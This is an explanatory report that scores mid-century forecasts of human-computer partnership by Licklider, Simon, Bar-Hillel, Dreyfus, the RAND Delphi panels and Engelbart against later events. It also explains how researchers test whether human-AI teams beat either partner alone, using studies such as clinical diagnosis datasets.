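# How mid-century forecasts of human-computer symbiosis held up

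## What symbiosis meant, and how a partnership can be tested

Human-computer symbiosis is a close working partnership in which a person and a computer think through a problem together. The term comes from J. C. R. Licklider's *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Licklider, an American psychologist, borrowed the image from the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree needs the insect to reproduce, and the insect needs the tree for food. He envisioned a partnership in which people would set the goals and judge the results while the computer did the routine work in between. No such partnership existed when he wrote. Others later forecast what pilots, chess players, translators, weather forecasters, doctors, programmers and mathematicians would contribute alongside machines, and many of those forecasts are now old enough to check.

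In the 1950s hardly anyone could think with a computer in that sense. Users prepared a job in advance, handed it to the computing centre, which ran jobs in batches, and came back later for a printout. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1959), in *A Quick Service Computer*, put the wait at MIT at between 3 and 36 hours. Finding a mistake in a program was therefore very slow. A programmer might need to see only 20 of the 1,000 or so values in the machine's memory, but could not know beforehand which 20, and requesting them one at a time would have taken at least 60 hours. So programmers had the machine print all the values and left most of them unread.

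McCarthy's remedy was time-sharing, in which the machine serves other users while one user reads and thinks. He hoped to cut the wait to about a second for some purposes, and to get programs written and working five times faster. A group at MIT first demonstrated such a system in November 1961, according to the anniversary history *Compatible Time-Sharing System (1961-1973)* (2011).

McCarthy mainly wanted quicker debugging. A few others, including Licklider and the engineer Douglas Engelbart, asked what would change if people could work with a computer in real time on problems they had not yet formulated. Licklider's example was a commander trying to direct a battle with a computer that delivers its answer the following week. Faster answers would fix that problem, but they would not settle how long a human commander would still be needed.

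### Three forecasts of the human role

By the end of 1960, three different forecasts were in print. Licklider expected a temporary partnership. He thought machines might well outdo the human brain eventually, but only after "a fairly long interim" in which people and computers together made the main intellectual advances. The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel (1960), in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, expected a permanent partnership, at least in translation, because he thought fully automatic, high-quality translation was unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, forecast that machines would be able to take over every human function in organisations in "much less than twenty-five years", in an essay quoted by Langlois (2002) in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*.

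Licklider's and Bar-Hillel's forecasts are easy to confuse. In 1961 both men would have given much the same advice, to build machines for people to work with, and a partnership that goes well for ten years supports both forecasts equally. They disagree about what happens as the machine improves, so a good result for one team, at one date and with one machine, can't settle which of them was right. Simon's forecast is the easiest to check because it has a deadline.

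### Two tests of a partnership

Any claim that a partnership works needs a baseline. Researchers use two, which Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) distinguish in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* *Human augmentation* means that the person and machine together do better than the person alone. *Synergy* means that they do better together than either one alone.

People working with a program can do better than they would alone but still do worse than the program alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment in which people used the same interface for several tasks, working with an AI program that was right 73% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the program, which was 4 points below the program alone. When classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the program, which was better than either alone.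 Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are worse than the program at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it.

Licklider promised only that the partnership would work "much more effectively than man alone". In 1960 there was little reason to ask for more, since few machines could do any of this work alone. Once a machine can, augmentation (the team outperforming the person alone) is no longer enough to justify keeping the person on performance grounds. Researchers often still test only for augmentation. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) pointed out that earlier studies had found AI explanations to improve a team's accuracy only in settings where the AI would have done better without the person. Of the 1,955 experimental comparisons that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled in *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), only 171 also measured the AI alone.

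Synergy is a result, and *complementarity* makes it possible because each partner supplies something the other lacks. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) instead uses "complementarity" for a pair that beats both its members, which is synergy. This section separates the two because a team can have complementarity and gain almost nothing from it. In tests reported in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), people were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of items, so choosing correctly between them every time could have added nearly nine points to the AI's 68.9%. The combined system reached only 69.3% because it used the AI's confidence to decide when to consult a person, and the AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

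Complementarity also requires more than having a human on the team. It needs a concrete source, as *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) notes, drawing on earlier work. For instance, the person may have information that the machine lacks, or a different model of the world. *Durable complementarity* is the claim that complementarity will last even as machines keep improving. Bar-Hillel's forecast depends on this claim, but Licklider's doesn't.

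### Errors corrected and right answers spoiled

Suppose a machine handles 100 cases and gets 10 wrong. A person checks its answers, corrects 4 of the errors, and overrules 3 answers that were right. The pair scores 90 + 4 − 3 = 91, one more than the machine alone. Now suppose a better machine gets only 2 cases wrong. The same person corrects 1 of those errors and again overrules 3 right answers. The pair scores 98 + 1 − 3 = 96, two fewer than the machine alone.

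If the person alone would have scored 85, the pair passes the augmentation test both times, by 6 points with the old machine and 11 with the new one. Anyone who measured only augmentation would conclude that the partnership was improving, even though the new machine would have scored higher without the person. The person was still catching at least as large a share of the errors, 1 out of 2 compared with 4 out of 10 before, but the new machine left fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil.

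So the pair beats the machine when the person corrects more errors than they introduce. Let *e* be the machine's error rate, *c* the share of its errors that the person corrects, and *s* the share of its right answers that the person spoils. The pair does better than the machine when *ce* > *s*(1 − *e*), or *e* > *s*/(*s* + *c*). For the first machine, *c* is 4/10 and *s* is 3/90, which puts the threshold at 1/13, or about 7.7%. If *c* and *s* stay fixed, the person improves the results of any machine with a higher error rate and worsens those of any machine with a lower one. To improve the results of a machine with a 2% error rate, a person who corrects half its errors has to spoil fewer than 1 in 98 of its right answers. Synergy also requires the machine to correct more errors in the person's answers than it introduces.

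Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi formalised this condition in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (October 2026). For every case, they record whether the person's first judgement, the machine's judgement and the final decision were each right, which gives eight possible patterns. Human correction holds when people who keep their own judgement after the machine disagrees are right more often than wrong, and algorithmic correction holds when people who switch to the machine's judgement are right more often than wrong. They prove that, if the final decision always follows the shared judgement when person and machine agree, synergy occurs exactly when both conditions hold. If the machine is more accurate than the person, synergy occurs exactly when human correction holds. The mathematics is simple, but experimenters can use the result to decide what to count.

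They then applied it to seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians made a diagnosis, saw the machine's, and made a final decision. The last two columns below come from adding up the paper's counts of individual judgements.

| Task | Clinician alone | Machine alone | Pair | Machine errors corrected | Right machine answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
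| Heart tracings (ECG) | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Endoscopy: bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Endoscopy: inflammatory lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Endoscopy: ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
| Endoscopy: colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

The pair beat the clinician alone in all seven datasets, but it beat the machine alone in only three: X-rays, colitis and colorectal lesions. Those are also the three in which the clinicians alone were more accurate than the machine.

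In the other four datasets, clinicians lost far more by overruling the machine than by deferring to it. In the knee study, radiologists followed the machine into an error 21 times but kept their own wrong answer against a correct machine 238 times. The corresponding counts were 12 and 102 for the heart tracings, 75 and 649 for bleeding, and 61 and 350 for inflammatory lesions. Campagner and colleagues call the pattern of losses a "dominance trap" and suggest that a strong machine erodes people's readiness to correct it, but their counts better fit an explanation in which clinicians overrule the machine too often.

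The seven datasets are weak evidence about real practice, though. Five used a simulated AI, so the experimenters chose how often it was wrong. Both studies that used a real program found synergy, but the largest gain, about 9 points over the clinicians alone, comes from 7 orthopaedists reading 12 images.

Counting corrections also misses cases where a person and an AI talk a problem over and reach an answer that neither had at the start, because it treats the pair as choosing between two finished answers. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) tested for this by splitting questions according to whether the AI could solve them alone. If people were only copying the AI, they should have gained nothing on the questions it could not solve, but they improved on their solo performance by 0.80 on the study's scale, compared with 1.40 on the questions it could solve.

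In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) ask whether the person's contribution has to vanish as machines improve. They model a decision-maker who has some private information and receives a machine's recommendation. The recommendation helps to the extent that it adds something the person did not know and hurts to the extent that the person misuses it. The misuse they study is double-counting. For example, a doctor might take the AI's opinion as independent confirmation when both opinions rest on the same test results.

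The outcome then depends on how much the two sources of information overlap. With little overlap, the pair performs best at first, and the machine alone overtakes it as the machine improves. With moderate overlap, a weak machine makes the person's decisions worse, a stronger one makes the pair best for a while, and the machine alone is best later. With heavy overlap, the pair is never best. The machine alone eventually performs best in all three cases, but this result assumes that people never get better at using the machine, which limits its apparent support for Licklider over Bar-Hillel. A person who combined the two sources perfectly could not do worse with both than with either one alone.

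### Which forecasts can be checked

A forecast of the human role can be checked only if someone put it on record and later evidence bears on it. This report uses aviation, chess, translation, weather forecasting, medicine, programming and mathematics as cases because they meet both conditions.

This selection over-represents tasks with clear scores, such as playing games and forecasting storms. Nobody keeps comparable scores for managers or diplomats. Engineers also need clear scores to improve a machine, so people may well lose their role sooner in these fields than elsewhere.

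About 85% of the results that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled in 2024 came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options. Compared with the better partner working alone, human-machine pairs did worse on these tasks than on the much smaller number that involved creating something. The analysis also had to exclude any task that a person or a machine could not do alone. It therefore left out problems that people could not even formulate without a computer's help, which Licklider hoped the partnership would open up.

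### Results, jobs and authority

Even a perfect score would show only whether the person improves the result. It would not show whether the job survives or who holds authority over the decision, though people tend to confuse these three questions.

In the essay that Langlois discusses, Simon wrote that predicting what machines can do "says nothing of how we shall use them". Suppose computers are a thousand times faster than bookkeepers at arithmetic but only a hundred times faster than stenographers at taking dictation. Simon expected the share of bookkeepers in the workforce to fall and the share of stenographers to rise, even though computers are faster at both jobs, because firms gain most by using machines where their advantage is largest. By this argument, people can keep a job after machines become better at it. People can also lose a job while they still improve the result, if the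 improvement is worth less than their wage.

Who has the final say depends on law and custom as well as skill. In more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed in 2024, a person made the final decision after getting the machine's input, and on average those pairs did worse than the better partner alone. There can still be good legal, ethical or safety reasons to give a person the final decision. Ferrario and colleagues note that a comparison of accuracy leaves out legal compliance, accountability, the time and attention the partnership takes, and whether its gains last through the next software update. A rule that a doctor must sign off every diagnosis is therefore evidence of who answers for mistakes, but finding out whether the doctor prevents any requires a separate measurement.

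## Licklider's 1960 forecast, item by item

Licklider based his case for the partnership on a record of his own working hours. He had looked for a time-and-motion study of scientific thinking, like those made of factory work, but found nothing comparable. So in the spring and summer of 1957 he tried to log what he did at work. Logging soon became his main activity, and he had to scale the plan back. He estimated that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think.

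Licklider's best example comes from hearing research, his own field. He needed to compare six experiments on how well people understand speech against background noise. No two experimenters had measured the ratio of speech to noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making their numbers comparable. He then had his answer in a few seconds. He also noticed that he was choosing problems largely by how much clerical work they needed, when he should have chosen them by whether he could solve them.

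The evidence is thin because the study had only one subject, who was also the observer, as Licklider acknowledged. If the figure is right, a machine that did all of that 85% instantly would let the same thinking be done in 15% of the time, making the thinker nearly seven times as fast. If the machine could do only half of it, the gain would fall to about 1.7 times. So a lot depends on how much of the preparation was routine, and the six experiments are a doubtful case. Converting the numbers is routine, but someone first has to decide which definitions of noise can be converted into each other. The 85% also included learning things Licklider needed to know, which is hard to hand over to anyone.

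### Who would do what

Licklider then compared people with the computers of 1960. He called people "noisy, narrow-band devices", but their nervous systems do many things at once, and they can change plans when they get new information. Computers were fast and accurate, but they did only one or a few elementary operations at a time and followed their programs. The two were complementary because each could easily do things that were difficult or impossible for the other. He also warned that generalising about computers was hazardous because their capabilities were "increasing almost daily", so he had little reason to expect the contrast to last.

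Licklider divided the work between people and computers. People would set goals, ask questions, propose hypotheses and judge results. They would remember, for example, that somebody had done relevant work around 1947, and have an idea which journals might have published it. They would also take over when the program had no routine for a situation or when something very improbable happened. The computer would turn a hypothesis into a model, test the model against data, plot the results and, where it had enough data, calculate the merits of a proposed action. It would also attempt diagnosis and pattern-matching, but there it would have "a clearly secondary status".

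Licklider did not count two kinds of system as symbiosis. In the first, a machine only extends someone's arm or eye, which he saw as one partner and a tool. In the second, engineers tried to automate the whole system and couldn't, so operators do whatever is left over. He wrote that these operators are "there more to help than to be helped". They can stay in such a system for decades, so their presence alone is not evidence for his forecast.

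### A partnership that was supposed to end

Licklider expected the partnership between people and computers to end, although *Man-Computer Symbiosis* is often cited as an alternative to artificial intelligence in which computers assist people and never replace them. He chose not to argue with "(other) enthusiasts for artificial intelligence", including himself among them with the word "other", and granted that machines would eventually do the best thinking without people. The concession was partly diplomatic, but he gave reasons for it, including a program that proved geometry theorems at about the pace of Brooklyn high school students and made similar mistakes.

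He didn't even reserve the choice of goals for people permanently. They would set the goals "of course, at least in the early years".

Licklider took his dates from an Air Force study group, which estimated that it would be 1980 before machines alone could do much thinking of military significance. He split the 20 years that left into five to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that "the 15 may be 10 or 500". On those numbers, the partnership could end at any time from 1975 to 2465.

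Licklider's range is too wide to score. It includes Simon's deadline of about 1985, so he and Simon did not strictly contradict each other. His remaining claim is that a period of productive partnership would come before machines that think better alone. The paper's smaller forecasts are easier to check.

### The score

| Forecast in 1960 | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Computers will divide their time among many users | MIT demonstrated this in 1961, and companies were selling it by the mid-1960s | Right |
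| Networked "thinking centers" that include library functions, in 10 to 15 years | The ARPANET connected its first sites in 1969, but most papers went online from the 1990s | Network right, library late |
| A 2,000-word speech recogniser in about five years | Harpy knew 1,011 words in 1976, and IBM's dictation system knew 5,000 in the mid-1980s | About 20 years late |
| Computers will not store scientific papers whole | Publishers and archives did this on a large scale from the 1990s | Wrong |
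| Company presidents will work with computers only as a hobby | Managers used them routinely by the 1990s | Wrong |
| People will remember who did the relevant work | Researchers mostly search for it by computer | Wrong by about 2000 |
| Computers will be secondary in diagnosis, pattern-matching and recognising relevance | Search engines took over much of the work on relevance in the 1990s, and image classifiers caught up with people in the 2010s | Right for decades |
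| Computers will learn to devise their own steps towards a stated goal | Programs that do this came into wide use in the 2020s | Right, but undated |
| Machines alone will do little military thinking before 1980 (the Air Force group) | They did little before 1980, or for long afterwards | Right as an earliest date |
| People will set the goals, "at least in the early years" | They did | Right, but vague |

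Time-sharing was the safest of these forecasts, since several groups were already working on it. Licklider argued for it because a large computer was too fast and too expensive to sit waiting for one person to think. He did not foresee that computers would become cheap enough to sit idle on a desk for most of the day, as they did from the late 1970s.

Licklider also wanted a display on which the person and the computer could both draw and write. He gave no date for this, and engineers achieved it quickly. In 1963 Ivan Sutherland's MIT program Sketchpad let a user draw on a screen with a light pen while the computer tidied up the lines. By the end of the decade a system at RAND, a research institute in California, could read hand-printed letters, another capability he had asked for.

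The network Licklider forecast arrived on time. ARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, linked the first two computers of its ARPANET in October 1969, and the network had dozens of sites by 1975. Licklider's 1960 paper described a network for sharing computers and documents but did not mention people using it to talk to one another. He added that use in *The Computer as a Communication Device* (1968), where he and Robert Taylor predicted that within a few years people would "communicate more effectively through a machine than face to face". The claim about effectiveness is debatable, but email, invented in 1971, became one of the ARPANET's main uses within a few years.

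### Speech recognition

The clearest miss was on speech recognition, which fell within Licklider's own speciality. By 1960 laboratories could recognise naturally spoken digits 98% of the time. He thought real partnership would need about 2,000 words, half of them technical. Acousticians and linguists agreed that nobody could build such a recogniser yet, but he reported that several organisations would happily accept the task "on a five-year basis", provided that people spoke clearly, as if dictating, and had no unusual accent.

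ARPA began a five-year speech programme in 1971 with a target of 1,000 words, half the vocabulary in Licklider's forecast. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the programme's goals in 1976, understanding about 95% of test sentences, which had to fit a narrow grammar. Harpy's task was harder than Licklider's in one respect, because its users spoke in connected sentences. IBM's Tangora dictation system, whose users paused after each word, is a fairer comparison. It passed 2,000 words in the mid-1980s.

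Licklider predicted the method of speech recognition better than its timing. He wrote that two or three years earlier the estimate had been ten to fifteen years, because recognition seemed to depend on a slow accumulation of knowledge about speech. He lowered it to five because computers would speed up the research and because some researchers suspected that programs could do well "without the aid of much substantive knowledge" of speech. Those researchers were eventually proved right. Tangora relied mainly on statistics from recordings and text, and later systems used even less phonetics. But this approach needed far more computing power and data than anyone had in 1965, when the five years ended.

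### The limits Licklider set for computers

Licklider calculated that storing an appreciable fraction of the technical literature would take billions of bits and, "unless things change markedly, billions of dollars". Because storage would cost a dollar a bit, he concluded that computers would hold the citations and the quantitative parts of papers and the rest would stay in books. By the late 1980s one compact disc held about 5 billion bits.

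Within five years, Licklider had dropped one of the firmest limits in his 1960 forecast. From November 1961 until the final report of January 1964, he directed a study of future libraries, published as *Libraries of the Future* (1965). The book considered how the body of recorded knowledge might be stored in computers by 2000, a date that proved about right.

Licklider expected company presidents to stay away from computers because business moves slowly enough for specialists to operate the machines and report back in briefings and conferences. He thought a military commander, who might have only ten minutes to decide something, would need direct access, preferably by voice, since nobody could take a commander away from work to learn typing. He may well have been right about the pace of business, but managers started using computers anyway, once spreadsheets and email made the machines useful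 for small everyday jobs that never needed a briefing.

Licklider wrote that instructions to computers "specify courses", while instructions to people specify goals. People travelling from Boston to Los Angeles, for example, don't set off with every turn written down, but keep reducing the distance left. He was describing the computers of 1960 rather than a permanent limit, and he saw two ways to change them. Programmers could write programs that found their own procedures, or they could build up a stock of ready-made routines for users to call by name and string together.

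Licklider foresaw both routines that users call by name and programs that accept a goal in ordinary English and work out the steps. He thought the named routines would probably come first, and they did, which makes this one of the best forecasts in the paper. By the early 1970s, users of Unix, an operating system from Bell Labs, were chaining small named programs together in a single command. Programs that could work from a goal took about another 50 years.

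Overall, Licklider was better at predicting what engineers would build than what computers would not do. Engineers built nearly everything he expected, though some of it came late, and computers have passed most of the limits he predicted. Some of that difference comes from the form of the claims, because time can only confirm an undated forecast that something will be built and can only refute an undated forecast that computers will not do something. After 66 years, a forecaster with no skill might show the same pattern.

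The limits Licklider attributed to cost, such as the price of memory or the value of a president's time, no longer held by the 1990s. Those he attributed to what programs were unable to do mostly lasted longer. Computers remained poor at recognising patterns until the 2010s and at choosing their own steps until the 2020s. Judging relevance is an exception, because search engines were ranking documents usefully in the 1990s without understanding them. This pattern is only suggestive, since it comes from a handful of claims by one man.

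### Simon's deadline

Simon made two forecasts for about 1985. The first, in the essay that Langlois discusses, was about organisations. Then, in *The shape of automation for men and management* (1965), he expected machines to be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years.

Herbert Simon had been bolder in a 1957 talk written with his colleague Allen Newell. They said that machines could already think, learn and create, and that "in a visible future" machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind. Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020) puts the talk's time horizon at about ten years. Open Philanthropy (2016) cites the talk as an example of the field's early over-optimism.

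Simon's forecast failed. In 1985 a good dictation program still needed a pause after every word, and no robot could have tidied an ordinary kitchen. RealClearBooks' *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) agrees that Simon was wrong but suggests that the mistake may have been "only a matter of timing". That is generous, because without its date the forecast adds little to Licklider's earlier concession that machines would eventually overtake people. "Any work" also includes plumbing and nursing, not just desk work, so the forecast still has not fully come true.

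Simon's error matters for judging Licklider because the two forecasts would have led employers in 1965 to plan differently. An employer who trusted Simon's forecast had little reason to train people for careers lasting past 1985, while one who trusted Licklider's would have bought terminals, trained people to use them, and done well for decades.

### Dreyfus's case for keeping people involved

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought both men had conceded too much. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for RAND, he argued that people process information in three ways that no digital computer could copy. They keep many facts at the edge of awareness without listing them, they pick out what is essential, and they tolerate ambiguity.

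Dreyfus argued that the facts of a real problem don't come marked as essential or inessential, so a program has to separate them before it can plan a solution. Another program could do the separating, but it would need its own standard of what matters, and yet another program to supply that standard. The regress stops only when a programmer makes the choice. Dreyfus thought people escape it because they start with a vague sense that something is wrong and find out what they needed while putting it right.

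He made a similar argument about language. A word's meaning depends on the words around it, and their meanings depend on it in turn. A reader can leave all of these meanings a little vague and settle only what the moment requires, but a computer that had to fix each meaning exactly could not begin, because it would need the others first.

Dreyfus expected computers to do well at rote association and simple formal problems, such as elementary logic. He expected them to make only limited progress on complex formal problems like chess, and none on everyday language, riddles or distorted patterns. For the difficult areas, he recommended that a person find the promising line and structure the problem, and that the computer work out the details. He quoted a colleague's remark that person and computer together could accomplish "things that neither of them can do alone", though no one had measured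 such synergy by 1965.

The computer scientist Seymour Papert replied to Dreyfus in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), objecting to settling questions about machines by introspection. The fact that being human doesn't feel like being a computer tells us little about what a computer can do. The objection is a good one, because Dreyfus had described how people think they solve problems and used that description to infer limits on every other way of solving them.

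Dreyfus was right for a long time, and more right than Simon. Programs built from explicit rules did get stuck on everyday language, for much the reasons he gave. Neural networks, which are loosely modelled on the brain, later got past this obstacle by learning from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Dreyfus had allowed for something like this when he wrote that progress "must await computers of an entirely different sort", with the brain as the only prototype. But neural networks run on ordinary digital computers, which he had ruled out. His case for lasting cooperation between people and computers depended on the limits of rule-based programming, so it no longer held once programmers had another method.

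### The RAND survey of 1964

RAND also asked a group of experts to forecast dates. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, see a summary of the group's answers, and revise their own. They ran four rounds about two months apart. They approached roughly 150 people, of whom 82 took part. About half of the participants were RAND staff or consultants.

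The list included "man-machine symbiosis", described as a person extending their intelligence "by direct electromechanical interaction" between the brain and a computing machine. This meant a brain implant or something like it. The science panel's median date for it was 2020 and the automation panel's was 2010. Those dates were some 50 years away, but they aren't comparable with the five years Licklider had allowed, because he wanted a desk, a screen and a shared computer.

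Members of both panels disagreed widely about when the brain link would arrive, which the medians don't show. A quarter of the science panel expected it by 1990, and at least another quarter said never. The middle half of the automation panel's answers ran from 1985 to 2600. Gordon and Helmer found that, across the survey, the middle half of answers for an event expected in *x* years typically ran from about two-thirds of *x* to five-thirds of *x*. For a median of 2020, that would be roughly 2001 to 2057, so the panels were far less certain about this item than about most. Both median dates have passed. Surgeons have implanted devices that let paralysed people move a cursor by thought, but these restore an ability rather than extend intelligence.

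The panels expected machines to become intelligent well before anyone connected one to a brain. In one round, the automation panel's median date for a machine that could comprehend a standard IQ test and score above 150 was 1995, with a middle range of 1985 to 2025. Gordon and Helmer then specified that "comprehend" meant only answering questions printed in English, perhaps with diagrams. In the next round, the median moved to 1990 and the range narrowed to 1984 to 2000. The experts agreed more closely but were still wrong by decades, since no machine in 1990 could have taken such a test.

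Licklider's own idea does appear in the report, in a list of things that had surprised the two organisers, both professional forecasters. Four years after Licklider's paper, they had still not anticipated "an actual symbiosis of man and machine", or the use of computers as "colleagues" rather than servants. But by 1967 one of them had accepted the idea. In *The Future of Science*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967) expected an "increasingly symbiotic relationship between man and machine" to help produce scientific breakthroughs.

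One panelist objected that a forecast can bring about what it predicts, a problem that also applies to Licklider. Gordon and Helmer answered the logical part of the objection. Let *f*(*x*) be the probability of an event after someone announces that its probability is *x*. If the announcement encourages people to make the event happen, *f* rises with *x*. The forecast is consistent wherever *f*(*x*) = *x*, and a continuous *f* always has at least one such point, so forecasters can allow for their own influence without circular reasoning. Gordon and Helmer admitted the practical danger that a forecaster becomes a "would-be manipulator of the future".

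Licklider helped bring about some of what he forecast. He wrote in 1960 that he hoped to foster the partnership between people and computers as well as describe it. In October 1962 he joined the Defense Department, where he ran ARPA's computing research and funded time-sharing projects at MIT and elsewhere. The office he set up there later built the ARPANET under his successors. Time-sharing and the network are two of the best forecasts in his paper, but his role in them makes them weak evidence that he could foresee what other people would do.

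## Engelbart's programme to augment the human intellect

Engelbart, who worked at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) in California, was one of the researchers Licklider funded. Licklider had divided the work between people and the computers of 1960, but Engelbart (1962), in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, was more interested in how people would change once they had better tools. He proposed a research programme to speed up that change. He defined augmenting the intellect as making people better at understanding and solving complex problems, including some that had seemed insoluble. He saw no particular reason why the gains shouldn't match those in personal travel since the days of horses and sailing boats.

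Engelbart's opening example was an architect designing a hillside building on a screen three feet across. The computer, which he called the "clerk", redraws the building from any angle and calculates that one window will reflect sunlight onto the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect's lists of specifications and considerations grow into a record of the thinking behind the design, which a builder or client can later explore and annotate.

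### The person and the tools as one system

Engelbart argued that an educated adult always has help in solving a complex problem: *artifacts* (physical tools, from pencils to computers), *language* (concepts and the symbols for them), *methodology* (procedures and strategies) and *training* in using all of these. He treated the trained person and these aids as a single system, and wanted to improve it as a whole.

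Engelbart expected little from changing one part alone. He gave the example of a typewriter with a pen-like reader that could copy any line already typed. If writers kept drafting in the old way, it would only save them some retyping. But a writer who noticed that revision now took little effort could put thoughts down in any order and quickly assemble them into a new draft, and might then keep more elaborate notes because they were easy to reuse. Engelbart thought most people pictured only the saved retyping, which made the whole prospect look "relatively barren".

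Arithmetic partly supports Engelbart. If a tool doubles the speed of a step that takes up a tenth of a job, the job takes only 5% less time. Any larger gain with that tool has to come from reorganising the other nine-tenths.

### A brick tied to a pencil

Engelbart suspected that the tools people write with affect how they think. It was easier to make a worse writing tool than a better one, so he and his colleagues tied a pencil to a brick and compared the results with typing and ordinary handwriting. Writing with the brick was slower and less precise. Hurrying made the letters bigger, and writing the passage out twice tired the hand. He thought that if a civilisation had had nothing better to write with, its records would have taken a different form, and the effort would have discouraged many people from doing calculations or writing out long arguments.

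The experiment showed only that fastening a pencil to a brick slows writing. The rest is a thought experiment, and Engelbart claimed only slight, intuitive support for his hypothesis. The result is also little evidence about the effect of better tools. The brick makes the hand the bottleneck, but with an ordinary pencil the bottleneck is often thinking, so a faster tool may speed up writing much less than the brick slows it.

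### Bootstrapping

Engelbart recommended starting with computer programmers. They often work alone on realistic problems, they already use computers, and anyone can check whether a finished program works. They would also be building the tools. He wanted a group of four to six people to develop aids for their own programming and then use those aids to build better ones, a strategy known as *bootstrapping*.

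Such gains compound. If each version of the tools made the group 10% faster at building the next, ten versions would make it about 2.6 times as fast. But if the tools helped with only half of the work, ten versions would make it only about 1.4 times as fast, and however many versions followed, it could never be more than twice as fast. This is a good argument for the goal Engelbart and English set their laboratory in *A Research Center for Augmenting Human Intellect* (1968), which was to do all of its work at the computer, even memos and scratch notes.

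Bootstrapping made it harder to collect evidence, though. Engelbart had earlier recommended controlled experiments with specially trained subjects, but by 1962 he had dropped them. He thought real progress would be obvious without sophisticated measurement, and that the group should bring in "more science" only if it saw no clear gains after a year or so. The people who designed and used the tools therefore also judged them.

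### NLS and the 1968 demonstration

The laboratory's system was called NLS, short for "oN-Line System". By 1968 it ran on a time-shared computer with twelve screens. Users pointed with a mouse, which the laboratory had invented, and typed on an ordinary keyboard. They could also use a keyset, a pad of five keys pressed in combinations. Five keys give 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, enough for the alphabet.

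NLS stored text as an outline of numbered statements, with links between them. A user could display only the top two levels, only the first line of each statement, or only the statements with the word "memory" within four words of "allocation". Engelbart and English wrote that skilled users might change the view several times in as many seconds.

In December 1968 Engelbart presented NLS at a computer conference in San Francisco, in a hall with 2,000 seats. The on-screen outline survives in *Doug's 1968 Demo* (Engelbart and English, 1968) and lists what the audience saw. Engelbart edited text and followed links on a map of the route home from work. He also shared his screen by video with colleagues at the laboratory in Menlo Park, and one of them showed how the group used NLS to write NLS. Charles Irby, who was in the audience and later joined the laboratory, recalled in *Doug Engelbart Introduction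 by Charles Irby* that he was "completely blown away".

The demonstration showed that a trained team could use such a system for everyday writing and programming, together and at a distance. Nobody compared the team with people using paper and telephones, so the demonstration could not show that the system helped them solve problems better. Engelbart and English reported measurements only of the devices. In their experiments the mouse did better than a light pen or a joystick, and the keyset became worth using after about five hours of practice. They also found that readers disliked numbered outlines at first but later preferred them, probably as anyone would who stayed at a laboratory where everything was written that way.

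### What Engelbart expected of people, and of AI

Engelbart's central forecast was that trained users and groups would evolve along with their tools. In 1962 he presented it through Joe, a fictional user a few years in the future. Joe's group begins with simple help in handling text, discovers methods nobody had foreseen, and ends up designing a more precise written language to share with the computer. Sociologists, lawyers and biologists get useful results after 15 hours of training. Joe reports that three people working together on the system are perhaps ten times as effective as three similar people without it. Engelbart made these numbers up, but his programme needed to carry out that comparison with unaided groups more than any other.

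Roland Berger's *Two computer scientists, two visions* contrasts Engelbart with John McCarthy, whose Stanford laboratory aimed to build a thinking machine, and calls their visions "diametrically opposed". That exaggerates the contrast. Engelbart listed artificial intelligence among the fields that augmentation research should borrow from. He remarked that, in a sense, people had been developing "artificial intelligence" for centuries by adding tools and methods to their natural abilities. But he didn't want to wait for artificial intelligence, because he thought the computers of 1962 were good enough to start the work.

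Joe's computer checks new arguments for inconsistency and redundancy, and it sometimes takes charge, asking Joe a series of questions to define a concept. But Joe's group considers it much less intelligent than any human helper they would hire.

In his report, Engelbart built people into the system without explicitly forecasting how long they would be needed. The person sets the goals, supervises the work and owns the system, and all the activity is meant to bring that person to an understanding from which the key decision can follow. Engelbart expected machines to keep improving "into the unlimited future" and people to incorporate each improvement.

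This sounds closer to Bar-Hillel's permanent partnership than to Licklider's interim one, but Engelbart gave no argument that the person would always have something to add. He compared people with the tools to people without them, which tests for augmentation but not for synergy. A system in which the computer did nearly all the thinking could have passed that test.

### The score

| Proposed or forecast | What happened | Result |
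|---|---|---|
| The mouse | Standard on personal computers by the 1990s | Spread |
| Links between pieces of text | The World Wide Web made them universal in the 1990s | Spread |
| Rearranging text on a screen | Word processors did this from the 1970s, and writers changed how they drafted | Spread |
| Colleagues copy a shared text, change it separately and merge the versions | Programmers now work this way, and shared online documents reached offices in the 2000s | Spread |
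| The chorded keyset | A few enthusiasts use one | Did not spread |
| Long training in shared methods | Most office workers pick up software as they go | Did not spread |
| Fairly sophisticated speech and handwriting input within ten years | It took several decades | Late |
| Large gains in group problem-solving | Nobody measured them | Untested |

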